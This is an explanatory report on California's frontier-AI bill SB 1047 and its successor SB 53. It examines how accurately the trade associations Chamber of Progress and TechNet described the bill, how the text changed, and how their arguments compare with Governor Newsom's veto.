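# Chamber of Progress and TechNet on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

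## What was SB 1047, and who are Chamber of Progress and TechNet?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the most powerful AI models. It would have required their developers to take precautions against very large harms, such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model had helped someone build. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Its opponents included Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two trade associations that companies fund to represent their shared interests to lawmakers. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill on which both groups also took positions.

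The bill changed a lot between March and August 2024, so whether a statement about it is accurate can depend on which version it describes.

### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In early 2024 that meant systems like GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The bill called the models it regulated "covered models". Wiener defined them by training compute, the total number of single arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's machines carry out while training a model. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion. The smallest computing cluster the bill regulated, capable of 10^20 operations per second, would take about twelve days at full theoretical speed to perform that many.

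SB 1047 used training compute as a stand-in for danger. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, includes Wiener's reasons. A model's average performance rises predictably with the compute used to train it, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models trained by then had probably used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests suggested that those models did not yet have the capabilities the bill addressed, but that much larger ones might. Wiener argued that a developer using ten times as much compute ought to check for them. That threshold, 10^26 operations, also matched the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In addition, a developer can calculate compute before training begins, when the bill's first duties applied and there is no model yet to test.

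It is still a rough measure, because better training methods can let a later model match an earlier one with fewer operations. The March text therefore also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability) as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In its analysis, the committee called this definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

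Other people often change a model after its developer has finished it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular use, and a derivative model is made by copying, modifying or fine-tuning another. Both matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change (the 2024 letters call these "open source"). Because a developer cannot take back parameters it has published, a law that makes developers responsible for derivatives burdens that developer more than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

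### The March 2024 version

The text of 20 March 2024 turned on something called a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one, after leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. A hazardous capability was one that someone could use to cause any of the following, where the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

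- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million or more in damage;
- damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's name for these outcomes was "critical harm".

Before training a covered model, the developer had to work out whether it could make the determination. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have set up inside California's Department of Technology. If it could not, it could still train the model, but it first had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, follow outside safety guidance, and write a safety and security protocol that specified its tests.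 It could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

After training, the developer tested the model and could try again to make the determination. A developer that still could not make it had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill excused a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped running the model until it complied. In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected that most developers of such powerful models would be unable to make the determination before training, so in practice most would have had to follow the safeguards.

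The Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. A court could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also required companies renting out very large computing clusters to identify their customers, and called for the state to create a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but praised CalCompute.

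### How the bill changed

The first substantial rewrite came within weeks. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, the positive safety determination became a "limited duty exemption", which a developer "may" seek, where the earlier version used "shall". The substance of the test and the perjury clause stayed the same. This version defined a derivative model as any modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. It set no limit on the amount of modification, so a covered model retrained at great expense would still count as a derivative, and the main duties fell only on developers of non-derivative models.

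The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists further versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported for Fortune that by the middle of July the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model. At that point it still required developers to certify compliance to a new state division under penalty of perjury. The bill that the legislature finally passed had neither the division nor the perjury penalty, so the August amendments must have removed them. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists other concessions. One replaced the original standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and another narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.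 Some supporters of regulation thought the result was watered down.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The final bill

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It dropped the benchmark test and instead had a state agency revise the compute threshold every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The dollar figure would rise only with inflation. As computing gets cheaper, 10^26 operations eventually cost less than $100 million, and from then on the price threshold determines which models the bill covers.

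The bill now had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. If the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used less compute than that, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties of care continued to apply to it. Read literally, the wording puts a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million in neither category, unless the person who fine-tuned it also combined it with other software. At the prices the main thresholds imply ($100 million for 10^26 operations), 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, so these derivatives were copies that cost roughly $10 million to $30 million to fine-tune. Kohler wrote that Wiener pointed to the $10 million figure as a response to open-source developers'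 worries.

The positive safety determination disappeared altogether, and every developer of a covered model now had the same duties. Before training, it had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- build the capability for a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and stopping every copy and derivative that the developer itself controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and review it every year.

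Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care, a familiar standard from negligence law, means doing what a careful developer would have done. Under the bill, courts were to consider, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with those of its peers.

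From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill also required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The statements and reports would have gone to the Attorney General rather than to a new regulator. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models from the earlier plan, mainly to approve the agency's regulations.

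The final text also changed the definition of critical harm. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime categories, which in the March version covered only damage measured in dollars.

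The penalty percentages stayed the same but applied to a smaller sum, the market price of the computing power used in training. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could seek these penalties only where a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions and damages were also available. The bill would have given way to any federal law that overrode state laws on the subject.

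### The two trade associations

Adam Kovacevich founded Chamber of Progress and is its chief executive. He incorporated it in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Chamber of Progress*. The group calls itself progressive, but some critics call it a corporate front group that opposes regulation and unions. Wikipedia names Amazon, Uber, Meta, Google, Apple, Twitter and StubHub among its funders. That list is undated and uses the name Twitter, which the company dropped in 2023, so it is weak evidence of who funded the group in 2024. Todd O'Boyle handled SB 1047 for the group.

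TechNet has a broader membership, which extends beyond AI to finance, energy and transport. One company that joined in June 2024 runs a marketplace for pet care. TechNet describes itself in *Our Story* as a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives whose members together employ more than 5 million people. It has ten offices, including one in Sacramento, the state capital. Linda Moore is its president and chief executive, and Dylan Hoffman worked on SB 1047 for the group.

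TechNet had several AI developers as members while the bill was pending. Its newsletter *AI in Action* (2024) identified Google and Scale AI as member companies that April. Scale AI had joined in the same batch as OpenAI, so OpenAI was also a member by then. TechNet announced on 6 June 2024 that Anthropic had joined. Google and Amazon executives sat on its executive council in April 2025 and still did in June 2026.

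Both associations opposed SB 1047 early. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed them among nine opponents, all industry bodies, for its hearing on 2 April. Neither spoke only for AI laboratories, but some of the same companies funded both. If Wikipedia's list held for 2024, Google was paying into both groups while opposing the bill under its own name, so the three objections were not fully independent.

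### Where the AI companies stood

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. They and the industry groups argued that it should have regulated harmful uses of models rather than their development. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, such as the spread of biological weapons. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* reports that Anthropic and Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support.

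In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that this kind of regulation was coming too early and that the industry should first agree on how to tie safety measures to growing capabilities, Goldman reported. Anthropic then proposed amendments to the bill. After the legislature adopted some of them, the company announced measured support. It argued that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away, and it doubted that the market or Congress would deal with the danger in time.

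TechNet opposed a bill that one of its members, a company the bill would have regulated, had come to favour. Two other members, OpenAI and Google, opposed it. An association's letter can't be read as the view of every member. Chamber of Progress had no comparable split among the large AI developers on Wikipedia's list, since Google and Meta both opposed the bill themselves.

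## Did the groups describe SB 1047 correctly?

The two groups described SB 1047 only partly correctly. Both were right that early versions carried a penalty of perjury, and TechNet's coalition was right that those versions caused problems for open-weight models. The legislature changed the bill on both points. Both groups were wrong that a developer had to certify a model as safe before it could go ahead. The objection that held up best was about how far developers of open-weight models would be held responsible for what other people did with them, and TechNet's coalition made it more fully than Chamber of Progress did.

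### Who signed which letter

Chamber of Progress (2024) sent the first letter, on its own, to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March 2024. It opposed the bill as Wiener had introduced it in February, under the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Its main concern was competition between established developers and new ones. It mentioned open models only in passing, when it called for more frontier models, "open and closed alike".

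TechNet objected as part of a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which is separate from Chamber of Progress despite the similar name. Eight organisations signed the coalition's first letter, dated 26 March, about the 20 March version of the bill. Ten signed the second, dated 8 May, about the 30 April version. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) posted the first letter, and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) posted the second. Dylan Hoffman signed both for TechNet.

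The California Chamber of Commerce issued its *Floor Alert*, a short appeal to legislators, on 23 August, before the final votes. The text named only CalChamber and called its partners "above organizations". TechNet may well have been one of them, but the alert's arguments can't safely be attributed to it. LegiScan lists no amendment after 22 August, so the bill had its final wording by then.

Chamber of Progress then joined seven other groups in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. The signers included NetChoice (2024), another trade association. Chamber of Progress announced the letter on 28 August in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). TechNet did not sign, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, one of its partners in May, did.

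Chamber of Progress also ran an undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It quotes a safety test that an Assembly committee moved to delete in June, so it describes the bill as it stood before that change.

### Certifying safety before testing

TechNet's coalition called the March text a catch-22 because, it said, a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before determining that the model was safe. On that reading, nobody could have begun training a frontier model.

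The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the bill did not require a positive safety determination before training. A developer only had to "determine whether it can make" one, and could train without one if it had the required safeguards. The February text used the same wording, so Chamber of Progress was also wrong to predict that this part of the bill would stop the development of covered models.

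Chamber of Progress overstated the difficulty when it called the determination "effectively impossible" to achieve. The February text allowed one if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a determination, or than a model outside the bill that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. A company catching up with its rivals might have qualified that way. The criticism was fair for a company building the most capable model to date, because that company could not have used this route and would have struggled to show anything about a model it had not yet built.

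By May, the coalition had replaced its catch-22 argument with a better one. It called the switch from a positive safety determination to a limited duty exemption "a distinction without a difference", because the test was the same and a developer that failed it faced the same safeguards. This was accurate, and it also meant that a developer without the exemption could still train a model. Yet the coalition's letter still opened with the old claim that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training.

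CalChamber later repeated the catch-22 argument, and this time it helped to change the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the argument in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, agreed that the exemption put developers in an impossible position, and proposed removing it. This did not reduce developers' duties, though, because the exemption was how they could avoid the bill's other requirements.

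Until the August amendments, the bill still had a smaller timing problem, because developers had to specify their tests before training. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he explained that developers would instead record specific tests before release, since testing often proceeds by trial and revision. CalChamber acknowledged in its floor alert that the amendments had touched on "the timing of training".

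### Perjury and prison

SB 1047 did contain a perjury clause for safety certificates from the start. TechNet's coalition warned of "potential criminal liability" and argued that nobody could be as certain as the certificate required. Chamber of Progress did not mention perjury in March, but it noted on its campaign page that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. It also reported that Wiener denied that the bill threatened anyone with prison.

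The groups' wording was more accurate, because a clause that creates a new way to commit perjury does expose people to prison. But Chamber of Progress also suggested that a developer could face a perjury charge for failing to imagine every way someone might misuse its model. Perjury requires a willfully false statement, so a developer that certified its honest view would not have committed it merely by missing a risk. The March text separately excused good-faith errors that the developer reported in time.

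The August amendments removed the clause. Calvin wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability, and that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply to the new statements of compliance. Lying in those statements could therefore still have been a crime. CalChamber listed perjury among the concerns the amendments had touched on, and the joint veto letter did not mention it.

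### Open-weight models and other people's changes

TechNet's coalition made two main arguments about open-weight models. It said that SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down, which they can't do to a copy on a stranger's computer, and that developers might be liable for uses they couldn't control. Either would give a company a reason not to publish its models' trained parameters, or weights.

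The shutdown argument had a sound basis in the early text. The bill's February version defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the control of "a person", rather than "the developer". Read broadly, that included anyone who had downloaded the model. By June, the bill had an exception for some licensed copies, but CalChamber called the exception hard to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly committee then narrowed the shutdown duty and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch. The final text covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

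CalChamber still complained about a kill switch in August, this time mainly as it applied to companies that run computing clusters. The final bill did require those companies to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using. But CalChamber also quoted a duty to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The bill no longer contained that wording and instead required the companies to assess whether a customer intended to train one.

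The coalition's related complaint, that incident reporting would require developers to monitor every downstream use of an open model, was weaker. The bill did not require developers to look for incidents, and the 72-hour deadline ran from when a developer learned of an incident or of facts pointing to one. The final text also required reports about derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

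The February text of SB 1047 partly supported Chamber of Progress's complaint about liability for other people's changes to a model. In March, the group argued that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties. Before releasing a model without a safety determination, a developer did need reasonable safeguards to stop people using it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. But the bill covered only critical harms. The group quoted as evidence a clause on dangerous abilities that appear only after outside experts modify a model to demonstrate them. That clause was about what a developer had to test for, and it did not make the developer liable for every later user.

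The August amendments limited this responsibility to harm that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. In that case, the original developer would not be liable. Chamber of Progress had also borrowed an example from Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker writes his own malicious code and uses a chatbot only to polish a phishing email. The final text addressed this by counting a cyberattack as a critical harm under its cyberattack provision only if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.

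CalChamber claimed in its floor alert that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs, like engine makers who are "automatically liable" for whatever someone builds around the engine. This was wrong about the final text, which required reasonable care and did not make liability automatic. In the joint veto letter, Chamber of Progress and its partners acknowledged that supporters had made amendments in good faith, and correctly described the standard as reasonable care. They then quoted members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do, which a reasonable care standard does not require.

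Still, CalChamber raised a good question in the same alert when it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if someone might later turn it into a weapons tool. The Assembly committee, which backed the bill, had noticed this difficulty in June. The version it reviewed made the original developer responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for training a covered model. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" this was possible. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

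The later change to reasonable care eased this problem for open-weight models, but no amendment solved it. A developer still had to test for the effects of later modifications, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also could not use a licence to pass its liability to the people who downloaded the model, because the bill voided such terms. Courts would have had to decide how much care was enough for a model that nobody could withdraw once it was released.

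### Startups and derivative models

Chamber of Progress argued that the bill gave "special treatment" to the largest existing models and to derivatives built on them, at the expense of startups training new models. This was half right, because the early texts exempted derivatives from most duties but did not exempt the established companies. OpenAI or Google would have had the same duties as a startup if it trained a new covered model from scratch. The comparison with models that already had a safety determination could even have helped a newcomer by letting it rely on a rival's earlier work.

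Many startups also build on other companies' models, so the exemption for derivatives would have protected them. On its campaign page, Chamber of Progress called derivatives "favored by large companies", but in the same passage it described frontier models as the tools startups use to build applications.

Wiener replied that the bill applied to "a very small handful" of developers whose models cost more than $100 million. He said most AI startups, and everyone building applications, would have "zero new duties". This reasonably described the market in early 2024, but the March text had no price threshold, and its benchmark test might eventually have covered a model that a startup trained cheaply. By early June, the bill included the $100 million threshold, and Wiener's description matched the text.

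The Assembly committee found a fault in how SB 1047 treated derivatives. A developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other machines and argue that the copy was an exempt derivative. The committee's amendments made the original developer responsible for both the model and the copy, which ended the special treatment that Chamber of Progress had criticised.

Amendments also removed or weakened two provisions meant to help startups. Early versions required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, which Senator Scott Wiener said would give small developers the same opportunities as large ones. The August amendments dropped this requirement after startups, as well as larger companies, complained. The final bill also planned for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, instead of creating it. In their letter requesting a veto, Chamber of Progress and its partners called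 it "a mere feasibility study". This was nearly accurate, since the final text only required a group to design a framework for the cluster if the legislature provided money. Wiener's office was less accurate in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which said the bill would establish the cluster.

### Small firms downstream

In March, TechNet's coalition claimed that the definition of a covered model included "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". This gave the wrong impression of who had duties. The early bill's definition of a developer excluded end users and companies building applications on other people's models, and its main duties did not apply to derivatives. However, it required the original developer to set reasonable requirements for people making derivatives, so a small firm might have faced new conditions in its contract or licence.

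In August, CalChamber made a different version of the argument, warning that startups, small businesses and researchers could lose access to the most capable models if the bill discouraged developers from releasing them. This was a prediction about how large companies would behave, so exempting small firms could not fully resolve it. Calvin replied that anyone spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could lower that figure. That was a good answer to the claim that the bill would regulate small firms directly, but not to the worry that they would have fewer open models to work with.

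### Three developers under the early and final texts

The table applies the bill to three imaginary developers. It assumes that the first startup fine-tunes a covered model; if the model weren't covered, the startup's case would be even simpler.

| Developer | February and March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A startup spends $2 million to fine-tune an existing model | No main duties, but the original developer may set conditions | No developer duties |
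| A startup spends $20 million to train its own model | No duties unless the model performs like a very large 2024 model | No developer duties |
| A company releases the weights of a $150 million model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A safety determination or full safeguards, with a shutdown duty that might extend to other people's copies | Safeguards, testing, audits and reasonable care, with a shutdown duty only for copies it controls |

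The price threshold mattered for the startup with a $20 million budget. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the startup could buy 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the compute threshold. Under the early texts, it could have become a covered developer once better training methods made each operation about five times as productive. Under the final text, it would have been exempt even if the state had lowered the compute threshold, because its model cost less than $100 million.

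The $150 million company had heavy duties under every version. Under the final text, it could publish the weights if it had tested the model, taken reasonable care and found no unreasonable risk. If it broke the law and someone was harmed as a result, it faced a civil penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, and possibly damages. A company that kept the same model on its own servers had the same duties, but it could still block a dangerous user or repair a safeguard after release.

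## Did the veto adopt the groups' reasons, and were their factual claims borne out?

Newsom agreed with TechNet's coalition that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and he partly shared both groups' preference for regulating how people use AI. He rejected the idea that there was nothing to regulate, and he did not accept that only the federal government should regulate AI. Chamber of Progress was right that nobody had used a model to cause mass casualties, but by the end of 2025 the dangers were no longer "entirely theoretical". TechNet's coalition was right in September 2024 that the federal government was acting, though a new president revoked the main federal order less than five months later.

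### Reactions to the veto

Neither group appears to have published a statement on the veto, and neither commented on it in the main press reports of the following days.

Chamber of Progress had wanted a veto and had released an AI-generated rock song urging Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The nearest thing to a reaction came in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, where Todd O'Boyle said he did not see Newsom as "too close to the tech community". He said the industry had often wished the governor would go a different way. That year, Newsom had signed a bill against "addictive feeds" for children, which Chamber of Progress opposed. O'Boyle was talking about the governor's record and did not mention SB 1047.

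TechNet did commend Newsom for a veto in October 2025, but of a different bill, AB 1064, which dealt with children's use of AI.

TechNet and 13 other organisations requested a veto of SB 1047 in a letter of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). Chamber of Progress did not sign it, but had already made its case in the joint letter of August.

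### The veto message and the letters

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". TechNet's coalition had made much the same argument to him three weeks earlier. It said the bill was both too broad and too narrow because the bill equated size with risk, and warned that cheaper, more efficient models could cause critical harms "unchecked".

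Chamber of Progress and its partners had not made this argument in their joint letter. They criticised the price threshold only because cloud companies negotiate individual discounts, which makes an average market price hard to establish. That objection is about applying the threshold and doesn't depend on how well size measures danger.

If small models can be dangerous, lawmakers could extend the safety duties to them, or regulate what people do with models instead of the models themselves. TechNet's coalition wanted the second approach, and Newsom leaned the same way. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Chamber of Progress had been making a similar argument since early in the year. In *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), the group complained that the bill regulated developers instead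 of "problematic users, or even problematic applications".

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that it regulated whether a model was safe to release, not its functions, and left people free to use the model as they liked afterwards. He also argued that rules on uses would fail against the worst dangers, because people who have a general-purpose model can use it for almost anything. He was right about the bill, whose main duties applied before training and release. His second point is stronger for open-weight models than for those that stay on a company's own servers.

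Newsom disagreed with Chamber of Progress about what to do before harm occurs. In the NetChoice letter, Chamber of Progress and its partners had said that laws against bad actors could address any potential misuse. Newsom also wanted severe consequences for bad actors, but he called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails" as well, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" without naming anyone who held it. Chamber of Progress's description of the harms as theoretical came closer to that view than anything TechNet had signed. TechNet's coalition had written earlier in the year of "very real risks" and told Newsom in September that efforts to promote AI safety were critical.

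Newsom did not adopt another argument, from TechNet's coalition, that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions". He thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Their positions were still fairly close in practice, because both looked to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up to test advanced models and write guidance on them, as a basis for later policy. The California Chamber of Commerce and its partners offered to support a California executive order or bill the following year that built on the institute's work.

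In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open-weight models, liability for other people's changes, shutdown requirements or startups' access to the best models, all of which the groups had raised. His stated reasons therefore did not include the groups' most accurate criticism of the bill, that its duties were hard to apply to a model nobody could withdraw.

Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were the real ones. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models, and Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" only weeks before. Mowshowitz suspected the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. He knew of one person, Dean Ball, who took at least some of the veto message at face value. Chamber of Progress had borrowed Ball's phishing example.

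Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on such a bill depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. In *California Blinks*, Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own while the bill went through the legislature. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold. Still, none of this shows that either trade association changed his mind. KQED reported heavy lobbying on both sides, and Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill. Newsom could have found the argument about model size in TechNet's letter or in many other places.

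### Were the harms "entirely theoretical"?

In a letter from early 2024, Chamber of Progress said the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The joint letter in August called the harms "entirely theoretical", said there were no real-world examples of anyone misusing a foundation model to cause mass casualties, and quoted research to the effect that language models cannot acquire new skills. Chamber of Progress also called the harms theoretical in its own announcement.

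The statement about mass casualties was true in August 2024, and none of the later cases described below contradicts it. But supporters of SB 1047 had not claimed otherwise. Wiener's argument was about what much larger models might do. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause harms such as shutting down an electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and that large models might make this easier. The absence of a past disaster is weak evidence about whether he was right.

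The joint letter cited a ScienceDaily press release for its claim about new skills. The press release was about a 2024 study by Lu, Bigoulaeva, Sachdeva and colleagues, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, which tested whether language models develop abilities that nobody trained into them once they become large enough. In more than 1,000 experiments, the researchers compared models' performance with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with and without instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). Most of the supposed new abilities disappeared without these aids. The researchers concluded that the models were drawing on memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt).

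The models came from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families. The largest was the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020. They did not include GPT-4, which had been available for more than a year when Chamber of Progress signed the letter. SB 1047 was about even larger models.

The study also had little to do with misuse. The researchers found that models could do tasks when given instructions or examples, and a criminal can misuse a model that follows instructions even if it cannot learn anything independently. In the press release, one of the researchers, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, said it would be premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats, which supports Chamber of Progress. But his colleague Iryna Gurevych said in the same release that the results did not mean AI posed no threat at all. The joint letter included Tayyar Madabushi's point but not Gurevych's.

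A study of older models also could not establish what later ones would do. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who supported the bill, as saying that forty years earlier nobody, including him, had foreseen AI's progress.

The claim that the harms were entirely theoretical has held up least well. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. That July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions don't prove that a model can help someone build a weapon, but they show that both companies, which belonged to TechNet while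 SB 1047 was pending, took the possibility seriously enough to restrict their own products.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group. In a release about the group's report, Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise pointed to "concerning capability jumps across threat categories" in the companies' own reporting.

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because it includes actual crimes. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort money from them. In November it described an espionage campaign by what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few, and by Anthropic's estimate the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Neither report described mass casualties or damage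 near SB 1047's $500 million threshold, so these attacks would not have counted as critical harms, but they were early, smaller examples of the kind of misuse the bill addressed.

TechNet's coalition had made a more careful claim, that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". This was wrong for cyberattacks, since Anthropic detected the espionage campaign about a year after the letter. Anthropic's 2024 prediction that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away was more accurate. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear, because it consists of capability tests and precautions rather than attacks. The coalition was also inconsistent about timing. It warned that SB 1047 would stop California companies from building AI to defend against dangerous models from elsewhere, but that defence would be urgent only if such models were coming fairly soon.

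### Was the federal government already acting?

TechNet's coalition told Newsom that the federal government had a responsibility to act and was "taking action", which was true of the executive branch at the time. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model above the compute threshold that SB 1047 also used, and to share the results of their safety tests. On 29 August 2024, the day the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

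These measures did not do what SB 1047 would have done. The order required companies to report on their tests but did not forbid them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The agreements with the institute were voluntary. The institute's guidance on misuse, which the coalition called "safety standards," was also voluntary and was still a draft.

Congress had done less than the administration. The House Science Committee had recently approved nine AI bills, KQED reported, but all faced an uncertain future, and no committee had passed anything with the scope of SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, praised the veto in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024) and said the federal government should handle the issue. She told KQED that Congress and the administration were "both moving",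 which was true of the administration, but Congress had not yet passed a law.

That mattered because a president can undo another president's order. Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. In June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept testing models for cyber and biological risks under voluntary agreements, but with more emphasis on American competitiveness. So part of the federal work that TechNet's coalition had relied on ended, and another part continued in a changed form. Newsom had also relied on the institute, but he had allowed that Congress might not act.

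In 2025, the federal government put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into replacing them. In May, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their own AI regulations. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asking officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the decision was left to Congress and the courts.

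The two groups had different reasons in 2024 for wanting California to hold back. TechNet's coalition wanted consistent national rules and warned against undermining federal efforts. It argued for federal leadership but did not quite demand pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. The coalition did not ask Congress for such a law, and its offer to support a California bill the next year assumed that the state could still legislate. In the NetChoice letter, Chamber of Progress and its partners pointed to bills in California's own legislature that would punish misuse, and did not rely on federal action. They therefore objected to the kind of law SB 1047 was, not to the state making one.

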